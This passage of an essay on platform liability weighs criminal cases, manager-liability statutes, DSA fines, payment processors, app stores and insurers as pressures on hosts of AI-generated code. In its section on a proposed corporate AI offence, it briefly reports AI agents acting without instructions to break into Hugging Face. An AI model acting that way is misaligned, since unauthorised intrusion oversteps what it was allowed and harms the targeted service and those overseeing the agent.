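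The sentences also show why prison matters to Coffee's theory of deterrence. Rodriguez and Hill forfeited $6.37 million, the fees Samourai had earned, and the judge fined them $250,000 each. If they had faced only those payments, their total loss would have been $6.87 million. Coffee's condition, that the penalty multiplied by the chance of punishment must exceed the gain, then becomes:

p × $6.87 million > $6.37 million

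p > 93%

Those payments alone would have deterred them only if they had thought punishment almost certain. The judge ordered them to forfeit the full $237.8 million, but the authorities accepted the fees as settling that order. Political connections or public sympathy can weaken the threat of prison too. The Block's *Trump to review pardon for Samourai Wallet co-founder Keonne Rodriguez* (2025) reports that President Trump said he would look at pardoning Rodriguez. Trump had already pardoned Ross Ulbricht, who was convicted in 2015 over drug sales on Silk Road, the black market he created.

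The Backpage case is harder to assess. Prosecutors relied on the Travel Act, which makes it a federal crime to use the internet or other interstate facilities to promote certain illegal businesses, including prostitution. They alleged that staff had edited advertisements to remove wording that made the sale of sex obvious, and had copied sex workers' advertisements from rival sites to attract those workers as customers. If the allegations are true, Backpage's moderation was evidence of its guilt, because it showed that staff knew the advertisements were selling sex and published them anyway in disguised form.

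The defence describes the case very differently. Cohen Williams' *CW prepares to argue appeal raising matters of first impression* (2025), from the law firm that represents Spear, says he had never seen the advertisements in question and did not know they existed. The government responds that he aided the business that published them. ABC News' *Backpage.com founder Michael Lacey sentenced to 5 years in prison* also reports that the judge stopped the defendants from mentioning a 2013 memo by federal prosecutors. The prosecutors wrote that they had found no admissions from key participants that people were using the site for prostitution, and they recorded testimony that Backpage had made substantial efforts to prevent crime.

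The jury acquitted two other employees and convicted Lacey of only one count. In April 2024, the judge found too little evidence on 50 other counts against Lacey, 10 against Spear and 18 against Brunst (Brown, 2024). Carl Ferrer, the chief executive, had already pleaded guilty to conspiring to facilitate prostitution and launder money, according to the US Department of Justice. In June 2025, EFF and other groups joined FIRE's *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2025) supporting the three owners' appeal.

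The Backpage convictions only weakly support the idea that any executive can go to prison over users' posts. Backpage earned its money from the advertisements at issue, and prosecutors could point to things its staff had done to protect that income. A code host that gives everybody the same free account is in a much better legal position.

### Writing software that other people misuse

Tornado Cash is a mixer built on smart contracts, programs that run automatically on a blockchain, which is a public record of cryptocurrency transactions. After its developers gave up the ability to alter the main contracts, nobody could change them or switch them off. Two of those developers, Alexey Pertsev and Roman Storm, have been prosecuted in different countries with different standards of intent.

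Pertsev's case in the Netherlands covered about $1.2 billion in laundered cryptocurrency. The court held that he had "consciously accepted the significant chance" that the money came from crime, according to a translation of the ruling quoted in Blockworks' *Alexey Pertsev found guilty of money laundering, faces 64 months in prison*. It did not need to find that he wanted criminals to use the mixer. That standard is lower than the one in *Taamneh*, where the US Supreme Court required culpable participation even to make a company pay damages.

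*Can Code Commit a Crime?* (2026), by the DeFi Education Fund, an advocacy group that supports the developers, sets out the objections of Pertsev's appeal lawyer, Judith de Boer. She argues that the court treated the code as the criminal and then blamed the person who wrote it. She says nobody prosecutes a car maker when a robber uses one of its cars to get away, and asks whether a developer who cannot change a program should be held responsible forever for what strangers do with it.

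The comparison with cars is strong where a developer publishes a general tool and then has nothing more to do with it. It is weaker where the developers keep running a service around the tool and earn money from its use, because they still have choices to make. The argument about unchangeable code is also incomplete, because someone who deliberately gives up control of a program, knowing that thieves already use it, is responsible for that decision, though perhaps not for every theft that follows. Pertsev left detention in early 2025 to prepare for his appeal, which the court may not hear until 2027.

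A host in the EU has a defence that Pertsev lacked, the hosting exemption. The operator of a site with hundreds of millions of programs must know that some are malicious, and could easily be said to accept that risk, but under the exemption it is not liable unless it knows of specific illegal material. If *Coyote System* removes the exemption from services that rank users' uploads, that could help prosecutors as well as injured people.

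In New York, prosecutors accused Roman Storm, a developer of Tornado Cash, of facilitating the laundering of more than $1 billion. His lawyers argued that writing a tool with lawful and unlawful uses is not in itself a crime. According to Mayer Brown's *The Tornado Cash Trial's Mixed Verdict* (2025), they also pointed to the developers' attempts to block users by location. The jury convicted him of conspiring to operate an unlicensed money transmitting business, which carries up to five years in prison. It could not agree on money laundering or sanctions evasion, which together carry up to 40 years. The Block's *Tornado Cash developer Roman Storm's retrial pushed back to April 2027* (2026) reports that the judge has set a retrial for 26 April 2027 but has not ruled on Storm's request for an acquittal.

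Storm's lawyers have cited *Cox* to the judge. The comparison has some force, since it would be odd if knowing about customers' wrongdoing were not enough for damages in a copyright case but enough for prison in this one. But *Cox* is an interpretation of copyright law. Congress can make it a crime to move money that one knows is linked to crime, and a court would have to apply the terms of that statute.

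Storm's supporters fear that other programmers could be prosecuted too. Crypto Valley Journal's *Tornado Cash developer Roman Storm fights for acquittal in court* (2026) quotes the DeFi Education Fund's warning that a conviction would give the government "unlimited power to prosecute any software developer" whose code others misuse. That exaggerates the danger, because most software does not move money and the jury convicted Storm only of running a money transmitting business. Some members of Congress share the concern, however, and introduced a bipartisan bill in February 2026 to protect developers from prosecution.

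None of these cases depended on whether a person or a model wrote the material. The risk of prosecution therefore gives a host's managers reason to respond to reports and court orders and to avoid treating criminals as valued customers, but hardly any reason to ban AI-generated code.

### Laws aimed at managers

Some statutes make managers responsible without proof that they took part in a crime or knew about it. In the US, this kind of liability began with food and drug law. In *United States v. Dotterweich* (1943), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a drug company's president for the company's shipments of mislabelled and substandard medicines. The company itself was not convicted, because the jury could not agree on whether it was guilty.

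The defendant in *United States v. Park* (1975) was the president of Acme Markets, a national supermarket chain with about 36,000 employees. Inspectors had found rats in a Baltimore warehouse and written to him about it. He delegated the problem to subordinates, and inspectors found rats again. The Supreme Court held that an officer is guilty if he had the authority to prevent or correct the violation and failed to do so, unless he was powerless to prevent it. Park was fined $250, but officers can also be sent to prison. In 2016, a federal appeals court upheld three-month sentences for two egg company executives after a salmonella outbreak.

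This doctrine does not reach platform executives unless a statute creates that kind of offence. Slabe notes that the Supreme Court has largely confined criminal liability without fault to regulatory and public welfare offences with modest penalties. No federal law makes a social network's president guilty because a user posted something illegal. Executives can often get out of civil cases too. Meta, for example, persuaded a court to remove Mark Zuckerberg from New Mexico's child protection lawsuit.

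Congress has gone further with banks and other financial businesses, which commit a federal crime if they wilfully fail to maintain an adequate programme against money laundering. Changpeng Zhao, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, pleaded guilty in 2023 to causing such a failure and served four months in prison. Trump pardoned him in 2025. Because the crime was the failure to maintain an adequate programme, prosecutors did not have to prove that Zhao was a party to his customers' offences.

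The UK's Online Safety Act of 2023 applies a similar idea to platforms. The Irish Times says it makes managers personally responsible if a company systematically fails to remove material that endangers children. Before anyone could go to prison, the regulator, Ofcom, must find that the company has broken certain child safety duties and order it to fix the problem. If the company disobeys without a reasonable excuse, it commits an offence. A manager is also guilty if the offence happened with their consent or connivance, or because of their neglect. The maximum sentence is two years.

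Managers can also commit an offence under the Act by failing to take reasonable steps to make the company answer Ofcom's demands for information. Both rules are closer to the cases about refusing to cooperate than to the prosecutions of Somm and the Google executives. A manager gets a warning and a chance to comply, and does not commit an offence just because the platform missed one harmful post.

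### What Telegram changed after Durov's arrest

Granik cites the philosopher Jeff McMahan, who agrees with the former Twitter executive Bruce Daisley that threatening managers personally is the more effective deterrent. That opinion can be compared with what Telegram did.

The Insider's *Durov's anatomical theater* reports that Telegram largely ignored French requests for information before Durov's arrest, then began to provide data that helped the police identify suspects in crimes against children. In September 2024, Durov announced that Telegram would give authorities the phone numbers and IP addresses of people who broke its rules, in response to valid legal requests. Its previous policy had mentioned only terrorism suspects. In December, after years of declining, Telegram joined the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that helps platforms detect known images of child abuse.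 Durov has also acknowledged a growing criminal presence on Telegram and promised stronger moderation, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Telegram's Durov questioned in France over alleged illegal content on app* (2025).

Given the timing, the arrest very likely caused at least some of these changes. Telegram had faced criticism for years without changing course, and it improved most clearly in the conduct that French prosecutors had complained about. It is harder to know whether the threat of prison mattered more than the publicity or the risk that other governments would block the service. The improvement was also uneven, and critics quoted by The Insider still found Telegram's moderation opaque and its rules poorly enforced.

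Telegram is also unusual because Durov both owns and runs it, so prosecutors can threaten the person who can change its policy immediately. At a large listed company, the local manager whom the police can arrest may not have that power. When Brazil threatened to arrest an X executive in 2024 over posts that the company would not remove, X closed its Brazilian office, which put its staff out of reach. It complied with the court's orders only after Brazil blocked the entire service and X lost access to a large market.

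Russia has charged Durov too. In July 2026 it accused him of aiding terrorism and issued an international warrant, alleging that Telegram failed to remove channels that Ukrainian intelligence used to organise attacks. Connor (2026), in *Russia charges Telegram founder Durov with aiding terrorism*, reports that Telegram's account on X responded with a picture of Durov raising his middle finger. Durov lives in Dubai and can stay away from Russia, whereas France had him in custody. He may also consider the Russian charge illegitimate, but a criminal charge seems to change a company's conduct only when the state can arrest someone important to the company.

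### Slabe's proposed offence for AI companies

All the rules described so far require a human who did something, knew something or neglected a duty. This is a problem when an AI agent acts without instructions, as OpenAI's agents did when they broke into Hugging Face. An AI agent is not an employee or a senior manager and cannot have a guilty mind in law, so its acts are hard to attribute to the company in the United States or England.

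Slabe, a researcher on AI liability at ERA Cambridge, would solve this by making the company guilty of failing to prevent the harm. The model is a British offence in force since 2025. If somebody associated with a large organisation commits fraud to benefit it, the organisation is guilty unless it proves that it had reasonable procedures to prevent fraud. For AI, a prosecutor would have to prove two things:

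1. An AI system's conduct caused harm above a threshold set by statute.
2. The defendant developed and deployed the system. Using it internally would count as deployment, so a company could not escape because it was only running a test.

The company would then be convicted unless it proved that it had taken reasonable precautions and exercised due diligence. The prosecution would not have to prove what the AI system knew or intended.

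The legal scholar Mihailis Diamantis proposes instead to treat an AI system's conduct as the conduct of the company that controls it and benefits from it. Slabe thinks that rule would ignore the quality of the company's safeguards, since an employer is guilty of an employee's crime however careful it was. Prosecutors would also still have to prove a guilty state of mind. Diamantis would infer one from patterns of harmful conduct, but a pattern may be expensive to establish, and a single disastrous incident may not form one.

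Slabe concedes that this version is "in substance" a negligence offence that makes the defendant prove it was careful. The main objection is that a company could therefore be convicted even if the court thinks its precautions were as likely to be reasonable as not. Slabe justifies this by saying that the company holds the evidence. That is a good reason to make it disclose documents, but less obviously a reason to convict it when the documents leave the matter in doubt. *Park* only partly supports placing the burden on the defendant, because once an officer there produced evidence that he had been powerless, the prosecution had to disprove it.

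"Reasonable precautions" is also hard to define for a technology that changes every few months. A company might protect itself by producing impressive documents and copying its competitors, even if everybody's safeguards were poor. Slabe would answer that a public trial is the right place to examine those safeguards. But a jury would have to judge them after something had gone badly wrong, when almost any precaution the company had skipped would look obvious.

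The definition of the defendant also leaves a gap. If the code host builds its assistant on another company's model, the host has deployed the system but arguably not developed it, so it might fall outside the offence. The model's developer might be liable even if the host had removed the model's safeguards. And if the threshold of harm were high, the offence might not cover the Hugging Face attack that prompted the proposal, because the damage was contained.

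Others may complain that the offence is too lenient. Gabriel Weil, another legal scholar, argues that AI developers should pay for the damage their systems cause, however careful they were. Slabe is sympathetic to that rule for compensation but not for criminal punishment, because convicting a company that had done everything right would weaken the condemnation a conviction is supposed to express and could discourage useful work.

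Slabe expects few convictions and hopes the threat of one will improve the industry's habits. Under Coffee's formula, a small chance of conviction deters only if the penalty is very large, and the proposal does not specify a penalty. The proposed AI offence also punishes only the company, so nobody would go to jail under it either. By contrast, the workplace manslaughter offences that Slabe led the introduction of as a policy adviser in Australia exposed company officers to as much as 25 years in prison.

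## What exposure costs a company

YouTube's handling of copyright suggests that financial exposure can change a company's behaviour even when nobody risks prison over a user's pirated song. This is evidence against the argument that only prison deters because a company can treat any fine or settlement as a cost of doing business. *Foundations for Platform Liability*, an article by two American law professors (Spier and Van Loo, 2025), reports that YouTube took more than 1.5 billion copyright actions in 2022, over 99% of them automatically. The article credits the copyright safe harbour, which a host loses if it ignores valid notices. YouTube introduced its automatic matching system in 2007, the year Viacom sued it for $1 billion. Commercial motives also helped, because copyright owners can choose to leave a matching video up and collect its advertising revenue.

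A cost of doing business is still a cost, and a company has reason to avoid it whenever avoiding it is cheaper than paying.

### When a restriction is worth its price

A company that cares only about money will restrict material when

(Δp × L) + B > C + R

Here L is the size of a possible loss, such as a fine or a judgment with its legal bills, and Δp is how much the restriction reduces the probability of that loss. B is the business the company keeps by restricting the material, for example from advertisers who would otherwise leave. The restriction's costs are C, the cost of enforcing it, and R, the revenue the company gives up.

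Suppose the code host is considering a one-year ban on AI-generated programs. The numbers here are invented. In the first case, the ban would reduce the chance of a $40 million loss from 5% to 2%. In the second, the host already has strong legal protection, so the ban would reduce the chance only from 0.5% to 0.2%. In the third, the chances are the same as in the first, but a statute caps the loss at $10 million.

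| | Likely loss | Unlikely loss | Capped loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected loss avoided (Δp × L) | $1.2 million | $0.12 million | $0.3 million |
| Business kept (B) | $0.5 million | $0.5 million | $0.5 million |
| Total benefit | $1.7 million | $0.62 million | $0.8 million |
| Enforcement and lost revenue (C + R) | $1.4 million | $1.4 million | $1.4 million |
| Is the ban worth it? | Yes | No | No |

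Even in the first case, the host would probably not choose a ban. Suppose a malware scanner costs $0.3 million, drives away no customers and cuts the chance of the loss from 5% to 2.5%, which avoids an expected loss of $1 million. Assuming the host keeps the same business, it comes out $1.2 million ahead with the scanner and $0.3 million ahead with the ban. Anyone predicting a ban has to show that it is better for the host than the alternatives, as well as better than doing nothing.

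The inequality doesn't include prison, and it treats the company as a single decision-maker. In practice, managers make the decisions, and a manager whose bonus depends on this year's growth may care little about a fine that arrives after they have left. Personal penalties are useful for that reason, but that doesn't mean corporate penalties are useless.

### The Hua and Spier model

Section 230 makes L small or unlikely for many kinds of upload. *Holding Platforms Liable* (Hua and Spier, 2024) examines whether the law should make platforms pay more, using an economic model of a platform, its users and the "firms" that pay to reach them, such as advertisers. Harmful firms gain more from each interaction with a user than safe firms do, but they cause harm more often, and the expected harm is greater than their gain.

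The platform can keep harmful firms out by raising the price it charges per interaction or by paying for "auditing", which means investigating firms and blocking the harmful ones it finds. It announces its price and level of auditing, and firms then decide whether to join. The firms that remain after the audits interact with users, and anyone harmed sues.

Some invented numbers make the results easier to follow. Suppose each harmful event costs a user $100, and three firms in ten are harmful.

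| | Gain per interaction | Chance of harm | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful firm | $12 | 22% | $22 |
| Safe firm | $10 | 2% | $2 |

If firms can pay for all the harm they cause, a harmful firm expects to gain $12 and pay $22 in damages. It stays away even if the platform charges nothing, so platform liability is unnecessary.

If firms are completely judgment-proof, they ignore the harm. The platform charges $10, the most a safe firm will pay, and harmful firms also join because they still keep $2. Without liability, the platform does no audits, because they would cost money and lose it customers. If it must pay the full $100 for each harmful event, it earns $10 but expects to pay $22 whenever a harmful firm reaches a user. Blocking that interaction saves the platform $12, so auditing becomes worthwhile.

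Price becomes useful when firms can pay part of the damages. Suppose they can pay $20 per harmful event. A harmful firm then expects to pay $4.40 in damages and will pay the platform up to $7.60. A safe firm expects to pay $0.40 and will pay up to $9.60. The platform can set the lower price and attract everybody, or set the higher one and attract only safe firms. For every ten firms, it earns:

Low price: 10 × $7.60 = $76

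High price: 7 × $9.60 = $67.20

Without liability, the platform chooses the low price. If it is liable for the remaining $80 of each harm, it must subtract $64 from the first figure but only $11.20 from the second, which leaves $12 and $56. It therefore raises its price, which keeps the harmful firms out without any auditing. In this example, the price can separate the two types only if firms can pay more than $10 per harmful event, because below that amount harmful firms are willing to pay a higher price than safe ones.

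Full liability can also lead a platform to spend too much on auditing. When firms are completely judgment-proof, an interaction with a harmful firm costs society $10, because the user loses $22 and the firm gains $12. The platform saves $12 by preventing the interaction, which is $2 more than society saves. Liability of about $91 per harmful event, instead of $100, would reduce the platform's saving to $10.

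The case for liability is weaker in a marketplace, where buyers can refuse to buy. If buyers understand the risks and can see how carefully the marketplace checks its sellers, they will pay less for dangerous products, and the marketplace will lose money without any lawsuit. Liability is more useful if buyers can't see those checks, or if the product harms people who didn't choose the seller, such as a neighbour whose flat burns because of someone else's defective battery.

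Spier and Van Loo apply this reasoning to GirlsDoPorn, a studio that lied to young women to get them to appear in pornographic videos. The studio put the videos on Pornhub, where its channel received more than 600 million views. Many of the women asked Pornhub to remove the videos, but it left them online, presumably because it expected Section 230 to protect it. Twenty-two women won $12.8 million from the studio, which had declared bankruptcy. The studio was largely unable to pay damages and the women were not Pornhub's customers, so neither the studio's liability nor market pressure on Pornhub gave them much protection.

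### Where the model may fail for free services

The platform in Hua and Spier's model is a monopolist, as their 2023 draft states, and it collects money from the people who cause the harm. Hua and Spier also assume that suing costs nothing and that audits never block a safe firm by mistake. They then relax several of these assumptions. For example, competition between platforms can reduce the ideal level of liability, while litigation costs can raise or lower it.

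The assumption about payment causes the most trouble for a free service. A code host that charges uploaders nothing could raise its price only by introducing a fee, which would also deter volunteers. It also earns very little from most uploads. Suppose a safe upload is worth $10 to its author and carries the same $2 of expected harm as before, but brings the host only $0.50. A host liable for all the harm would lose $1.50 on every safe upload, so it would do better to close the service, even though each upload benefits society by $8. The model rules this out by assuming that the benefits to firms are large enough that the platform never loses money.

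Spier and Van Loo point out that users who pay nothing can still be profitable. They enlarge the audience that advertisers pay to reach, and their posts, such as a provocative conspiracy theory, may keep other people on the site. That is a good answer for a large social network but a poor one for a volunteer-run host without advertisements. In discussing Pornhub, they describe a better solution, which is to impose liability only after someone who appears in a video reports it. Under such a rule, a code host would face expected damages only for reported files, not for everything it stores.

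A free service also has less reason to avoid mistaken removals. Hua and Spier find that if audits sometimes block safe firms, the ideal level of liability stays the same or rises, because the platform loses those firms' payments and becomes more reluctant to audit. But a host loses almost nothing by wrongly deleting a free upload. Defenders of Section 230 fear such over-removal, and Spier and Van Loo acknowledge an example. After Congress created the exception for sex trafficking in 2018, some platforms removed all related sexual material, including what was legal. That law also threatened operators with prison, so it's unclear how much of the removal was due to that threat and how much to the risk of damages.

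### The fines under the Digital Services Act

The European Commission fined X €120 million on 5 December 2025, its first fine under the Digital Services Act (DSA). It found that X's paid blue check marks deceived users and that its archive of advertisements was inadequate (Pingen 2026, *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision*). X had also obstructed researchers who wanted data, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act*. The Commission fined two marketplaces in 2026, and the AliExpress fine was the largest of the three (Jahangir 2026, *EU Turns to Online Marketplaces After Record AliExpress Fine*).

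The last column shows how small a company's worldwide turnover would have to be for its fine to reach the DSA's maximum of 6%.

| Company | Date | Fine | Main breach | Turnover at which the fine is the maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 5 December 2025 | €120 million | Deceptive check marks and poor transparency | €2 billion |
| Temu | 28 May 2026 | €200 million | Inadequate assessment of the risk from illegal products | €3.3 billion |
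| AliExpress | 20 July 2026 | €550 million | Inadequate assessment of that risk and weak measures against it | €9.2 billion |

PDD Holdings, which owns Temu, reported revenue of more than $50 billion for 2024. If the whole group's revenue counts, Temu's fine was less than 0.5% of it, and the maximum fine would have been at least $3 billion. Outside estimates put X's own revenue at about $3 billion a year, which would make its fine between 4% and 5% of revenue.

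None of these companies was punished for failing to remove a particular post or product. *Commission fines Temu €200 million for breaching the Digital Services Act* (European Commission, 2026) explains that Temu had relied on general information about online shopping instead of evidence about its own site. A very high percentage of the chargers that mystery shoppers bought there failed basic safety tests. *Commission fines AliExpress €550 million for breaching the Digital Services Act* (European Commission, 2026) makes a similar complaint and quotes the commissioner responsible, Henna Virkkunen, as saying that "scale is not an excuse".

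X asked the EU's General Court to annul its fine, and in September 2026 the US Justice Department applied to support X's case (Cook and Chan, 2026, *EU vows to defend its stand against X*). AliExpress also plans to appeal (Oelofse, 2026, *AliExpress hit with record EU fine*). Temu submitted an action plan, which the Commission accepted in October (The Brussels Times, 2026, *EU forces Temu to act after €200m fine under European digital law*). It promised to analyse the risks on its own site, measure whether its precautions work and examine whether its recommendations spread illegal goods. So far these are only promises, made almost two years after the Commission opened its case. But the fine and the accompanying order produced a commitment to change without any threat of prison.

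More fines may follow. In November the European Commission (2026) announced a preliminary finding that TikTok had broken the DSA. On 3 December it reached a similar preliminary finding against Meta over scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram, some of which use AI-generated images of public figures to promote investments. In *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), the Commission says Meta should verify advertisers, make it easier to report scams in bulk and train its reviewers better. It did not propose banning AI-generated advertisements.

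Meta's case shows how a cap on fines can weaken deterrence. Suppose a quarter of the 10% of revenue that Meta projected from advertising for scams and illegal goods came from the EU, or 2.5% of its worldwide revenue each year. The Commission opened its case in April 2024, so by the time of the preliminary finding, two years and eight months later, that income would have added up to:

2.5% × 2.67 = 6.7% of a year's revenue

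Even the maximum fine would be smaller, and it might not be imposed. The comparison is rough, because revenue is not profit and Meta called the 10% estimate too broad, but some Meta staff had made a similar one. In an internal document reported by Reuters in November 2025, they estimated that the legally riskiest scam advertisements brought in $3.5 billion every six months, and judged that this almost certainly exceeded the cost of any regulatory settlement. Meta said the documents gave a selective picture.

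In addition to fines capped at 6%, the DSA allows periodic penalties of up to 5% of a company's average daily turnover for each day it delays complying with a Commission decision. A company can therefore profit from a slow investigation, but it would pay heavily for openly refusing to change afterwards.

### Settlements and legal bills

American lawsuits have no equivalent ceiling. Meta's settlement with the states was worth up to $17.1 billion, more than 8% of its 2025 revenue of about $200 billion. Its $4.2 million share of the Los Angeles verdict equaled about eleven minutes of that revenue.

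The states' demands, which Meta had put at more than $1.4 trillion, help to explain why it settled. If Meta had believed that a loss would really cost that much, paying $17.1 billion would have made sense as soon as the chance of losing exceeded:

$17.1 billion ÷ $1,400 billion = 1.2%

No court was likely to award the full amount, so Meta must have thought the risk of a smaller but still enormous judgment was well above 1.2%. Very large claims can therefore influence a company even when it expects to win.

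Small hosts can lose more to legal fees than to fines, because fines under the DSA grow with a company's turnover while legal fees mostly do not. For example, a volunteer-run code host that receives $60,000 a year in donations could be fined at most $3,600 under the 6% ceiling, which also applies to fines from national regulators. A single motion to dismiss an American lawsuit could cost it $40,000, the top of Inserra's range. That would take two-thirds of its annual income even if it won.

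A small host may therefore refuse whole categories of upload that it can't afford to check, whereas Meta can pay for a legal motion many times a day. A volunteer-run host is more likely than GitHub to ban AI-generated code for fear of legal costs.

### Card networks and payment processors

A company can also lose business because another company refuses to deal with it. Visa and Mastercard set rules for the banks and payment processors that handle card sales, and these impose conditions on websites. A site that breaks the conditions can lose card payments within days. This loss belongs under business kept in the inequality, and it can be both larger and more certain than a fine.

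Pornhub left the GirlsDoPorn videos online despite the women's complaints, but it acted much faster in December 2020. On 4 December, a New York Times column described videos of child abuse and rape on the site, and Visa and Mastercard began reviewing their dealings with Pornhub's owner. Pornhub restricted uploads to verified users on 8 December. Two days later, both networks blocked the use of their cards on the site, and Mastercard said it had confirmed that the site contained unlawful material. By 14 December, Pornhub had taken down all videos from unverified uploaders, which made up most of its library of more than 13 million.

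The law already prohibited videos of child abuse, but it did not require Pornhub to remove millions of other videos simply because their uploaders were unverified. The bad publicity and the card networks' review came at the same time, so it is impossible to say exactly how much each contributed to the removal.

In July 2022, a federal judge in California allowed a woman to sue Visa for allegedly helping Pornhub's owner profit from videos of her that were made when she was a child. Within a week, Visa and Mastercard suspended payments for advertising on Pornhub. Legal risk can therefore affect a platform indirectly, through a business partner that fears being sued.

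In July 2025, an Australian campaign group, Collective Shout, asked payment companies to stop serving game shops that sold games depicting rape, incest and child abuse. Within days, Steam, the largest shop for PC games, removed many sexual games and adopted a rule against material that might violate the standards of its payment processors, card networks or banks. On 24 July, the smaller shop itch.io hid all its adult works from search results without warning their creators. It began restoring the free ones about a week later because they involved no payments.

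Mastercard denied requiring any restrictions and said it allowed all lawful purchases. Valve, which runs Steam, replied that Mastercard had not dealt with it directly, but that processors had cited a Mastercard rule against transactions that could damage the brand. Both accounts can be true, because a processor that risks a penalty from Mastercard has reason to read such a vague rule broadly and loses little by dropping a few games. No American law required Steam or itch.io to remove most of what they removed, so for these games, at least, the sceptic is wrong that companies restrict material only when it exposes them to serious legal loss.

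Civitai, which hosts image models, announced in May 2025 that its card processor would leave because the processor was uncomfortable with AI-generated sexual material. Civitai refused to ban such material altogether and lost card payments on 23 May. That same week, it banned models of real people, saying it had to do so to continue talks with specialist payment companies.

Congress had just passed the Take It Down Act, which requires platforms to remove sexual images published without the subject's consent, including AI-generated ones, within 48 hours of a valid request. Platforms had a year to set up that process, and the Act did not prohibit models that imitate real people. Civitai went further than the law required in the hope of winning back payment companies, but it would not give up sexual material entirely, even to keep its processor. Presumably it would have lost too much revenue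 (R in the inequality).

### App stores

Apple and Google have similar power over any service whose users rely on a phone app. In November 2018, Apple removed Tumblr's app after child abuse images got past the social network's filters. About two and a half weeks later, Tumblr announced that from 17 December it would ban nearly all sexual images and videos, including lawful pornography.

Tumblr's chief executive at the time presented the ban as a separate decision about what kind of community it wanted, so Apple's pressure may not have been the only cause. But Matt Mullenweg, whose company bought Tumblr in 2019, wrote in 2022 that app stores and card companies made it practically impossible to bring the old policy back.

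Parler, a social network popular with American conservatives, was slower to comply. After the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021, Apple gave it 24 hours to produce a plan for moderating threats of violence. Apple found the response inadequate and removed the app. Google had already removed it from its own store, and Amazon soon stopped hosting the service. Parler returned to Apple's store that spring with stricter moderation, and its iPhone app hid some posts that were visible elsewhere. No law required these changes, and Section 230 protected Parler from most lawsuits over its users' posts.

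Parler may have resisted for commercial reasons. It had attracted users by promising to moderate less than its competitors, so giving in quickly would have hurt its business more than it hurt Tumblr's.

### Insurers

Insurance normally weakens deterrence. In the first example, a ban on AI-generated code was worthwhile because it saved the host $1.2 million in expected losses. If an insurer would cover all but $2 million of a $40 million loss, the saving falls to:

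3% × $2 million = $60,000

The ban would no longer be worth its cost unless the insurer charged a higher premium to hosts without a ban. If the insurer then excluded claims involving AI, the host would again bear the full $40 million and the ban would be worth its cost, though the malware scanner would still be the better choice.

Insurers have begun to write such exclusions. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies from January 2026. The insurer W. R. Berkley has drafted a much broader one for policies that cover directors' liability and professional mistakes. It excludes claims over material that anyone creates or distributes using AI, and claims that the customer failed to detect AI-generated material from a third party. AIG sought regulators' permission to use AI exclusions, but said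 it had no immediate plans to do so.

These exclusions do not require a platform to remove anything, and the law does not generally require a platform to buy this kind of insurance. There is little public evidence yet that a host has changed its rules because of an exclusion. But under Berkley's wording, unlike under Section 230 or the DSA's hosting exemption, a host's protection depends on whether a person or a model produced the upload. A host with such a policy would have a financial reason to treat an AI-written password stealer differently from one that a person wrote.

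## Whether platforms' rules on AI-generated material follow their exposure

Legal exposure only partly explains the rules on AI-generated material that platforms have adopted since 2022. If it determined them, platforms with similar risks would treat this material alike and would change their rules when the risks changed. Copyright risk accounts for several of the rules, but others come from sites that faced almost no legal risk and had too few people to check submissions.

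### Eight rules compared

Among the less familiar names in the table, Getty Images sells licences to use photographs, arXiv is a free online archive of research papers, and QEMU is an open-source program that lets one kind of computer run software written for another.

| Platform | Rule and year | Stated reason | Legal exposure at the time | Does exposure explain it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube | Creators must disclose realistic AI content (2024) | Viewers want to know what is real | Low in the US, with risk duties in the EU | Partly |
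| Meta | Labels AI content and removes less of it than before (2024) | Removal restricts speech unnecessarily | Low in the US, with risk duties in the EU | Partly |
| Steam | Developers must disclose AI content and confirm their rights (2024) | Better understanding of the risks | Copyright claims over games it sells | Largely |
| Getty Images | No AI-generated images from contributors (2022) | Unsettled copyright and privacy rights | Claims over images it licenses to customers | Largely |
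| Spotify | No unauthorised voice clones, and a filter for spam (2025) | Protecting artists' identities and royalties | Some, over voices and copyright | Only the rule on voices |
| Stack Overflow | No AI-written answers (2022) | Too many wrong answers for volunteers to check | Very low | No |
| arXiv | Computer science surveys and position papers need prior peer review (2025) | A flood of papers that AI makes easy to write | Very low | No |
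| QEMU | No AI-generated code (2025) | Contributors cannot be sure they have the right to submit it | Uncertain copyright claims | Largely |

Legal exposure explains the rules best where the risk is copyright infringement and the organisation distributes the material as its own product. Section 230 does not protect against copyright claims. None of the eight rules was mainly a response to the kind of danger the password stealer poses, where a user's upload harms a stranger.

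Eight prominent policies cannot show how platforms behave in general, because restrictions make news and thousands of sites that accept AI-generated material have never announced a rule about it. Companies' stated reasons are also weak evidence of their motives. A company may cite its viewers' trust when it fears lawsuits, or blame the law for a refusal it wanted to make anyway.

Official data do not show platforms' motives either. The DSA requires large platforms to record their moderation decisions in a public database and to give the ground for each. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (2026) found that several platforms appeared to record illegal content as a breach of their own terms. Only Snapchat systematically marked when content was both, in 28.9% of cases. A removal recorded as a breach of terms may therefore be a response to the law.

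Platforms also copy one another, so their rules are not independent evidence. Vimeo requires creators to disclose realistic AI videos and gives almost the same reason as YouTube. The DSA requires YouTube, as a very large platform, to reduce risks such as deceptive deepfakes. Vimeo is not on the European Commission's list of very large platforms, so imitation or demand from viewers explains its rule better than that duty does.

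### How Valve, Meta and YouTube changed their rules

A rule change at a single company is better evidence, because much else about the company stays the same. Valve has changed its approach to AI on Steam twice.

In 2023 a small developer complained on Reddit that Valve had refused a game for the second time because of its "fairly obviously AI-generated" material. According to TechPowerUp, Valve objected that the developer did not own the necessary rights. Valve told journalists that its reviews reflected current copyright law, not an opinion about AI. Valve had reason to be careful because it sells the games on Steam and keeps a share of the price, so a copyright owner could accuse it of distributing infringing copies itself. Artists and Getty Images had recently sued the makers of image generators, and no court had yet decided whether those tools infringed copyright.

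On 10 January 2024, Valve replaced these refusals with a disclosure requirement. Wiggin's *Valve announces AI policy* explains that developers had to describe two kinds of AI content: art, code, sound and other material made during development, and material that the game generates while someone plays it. For material made during development, they also had to confirm that they had the right to use it, according to *New rules for AI-generated games on the STEAM platform* from PRV, the Swedish intellectual property office. For material generated during play, they had to describe the safeguards that stop the game from producing illegal material.

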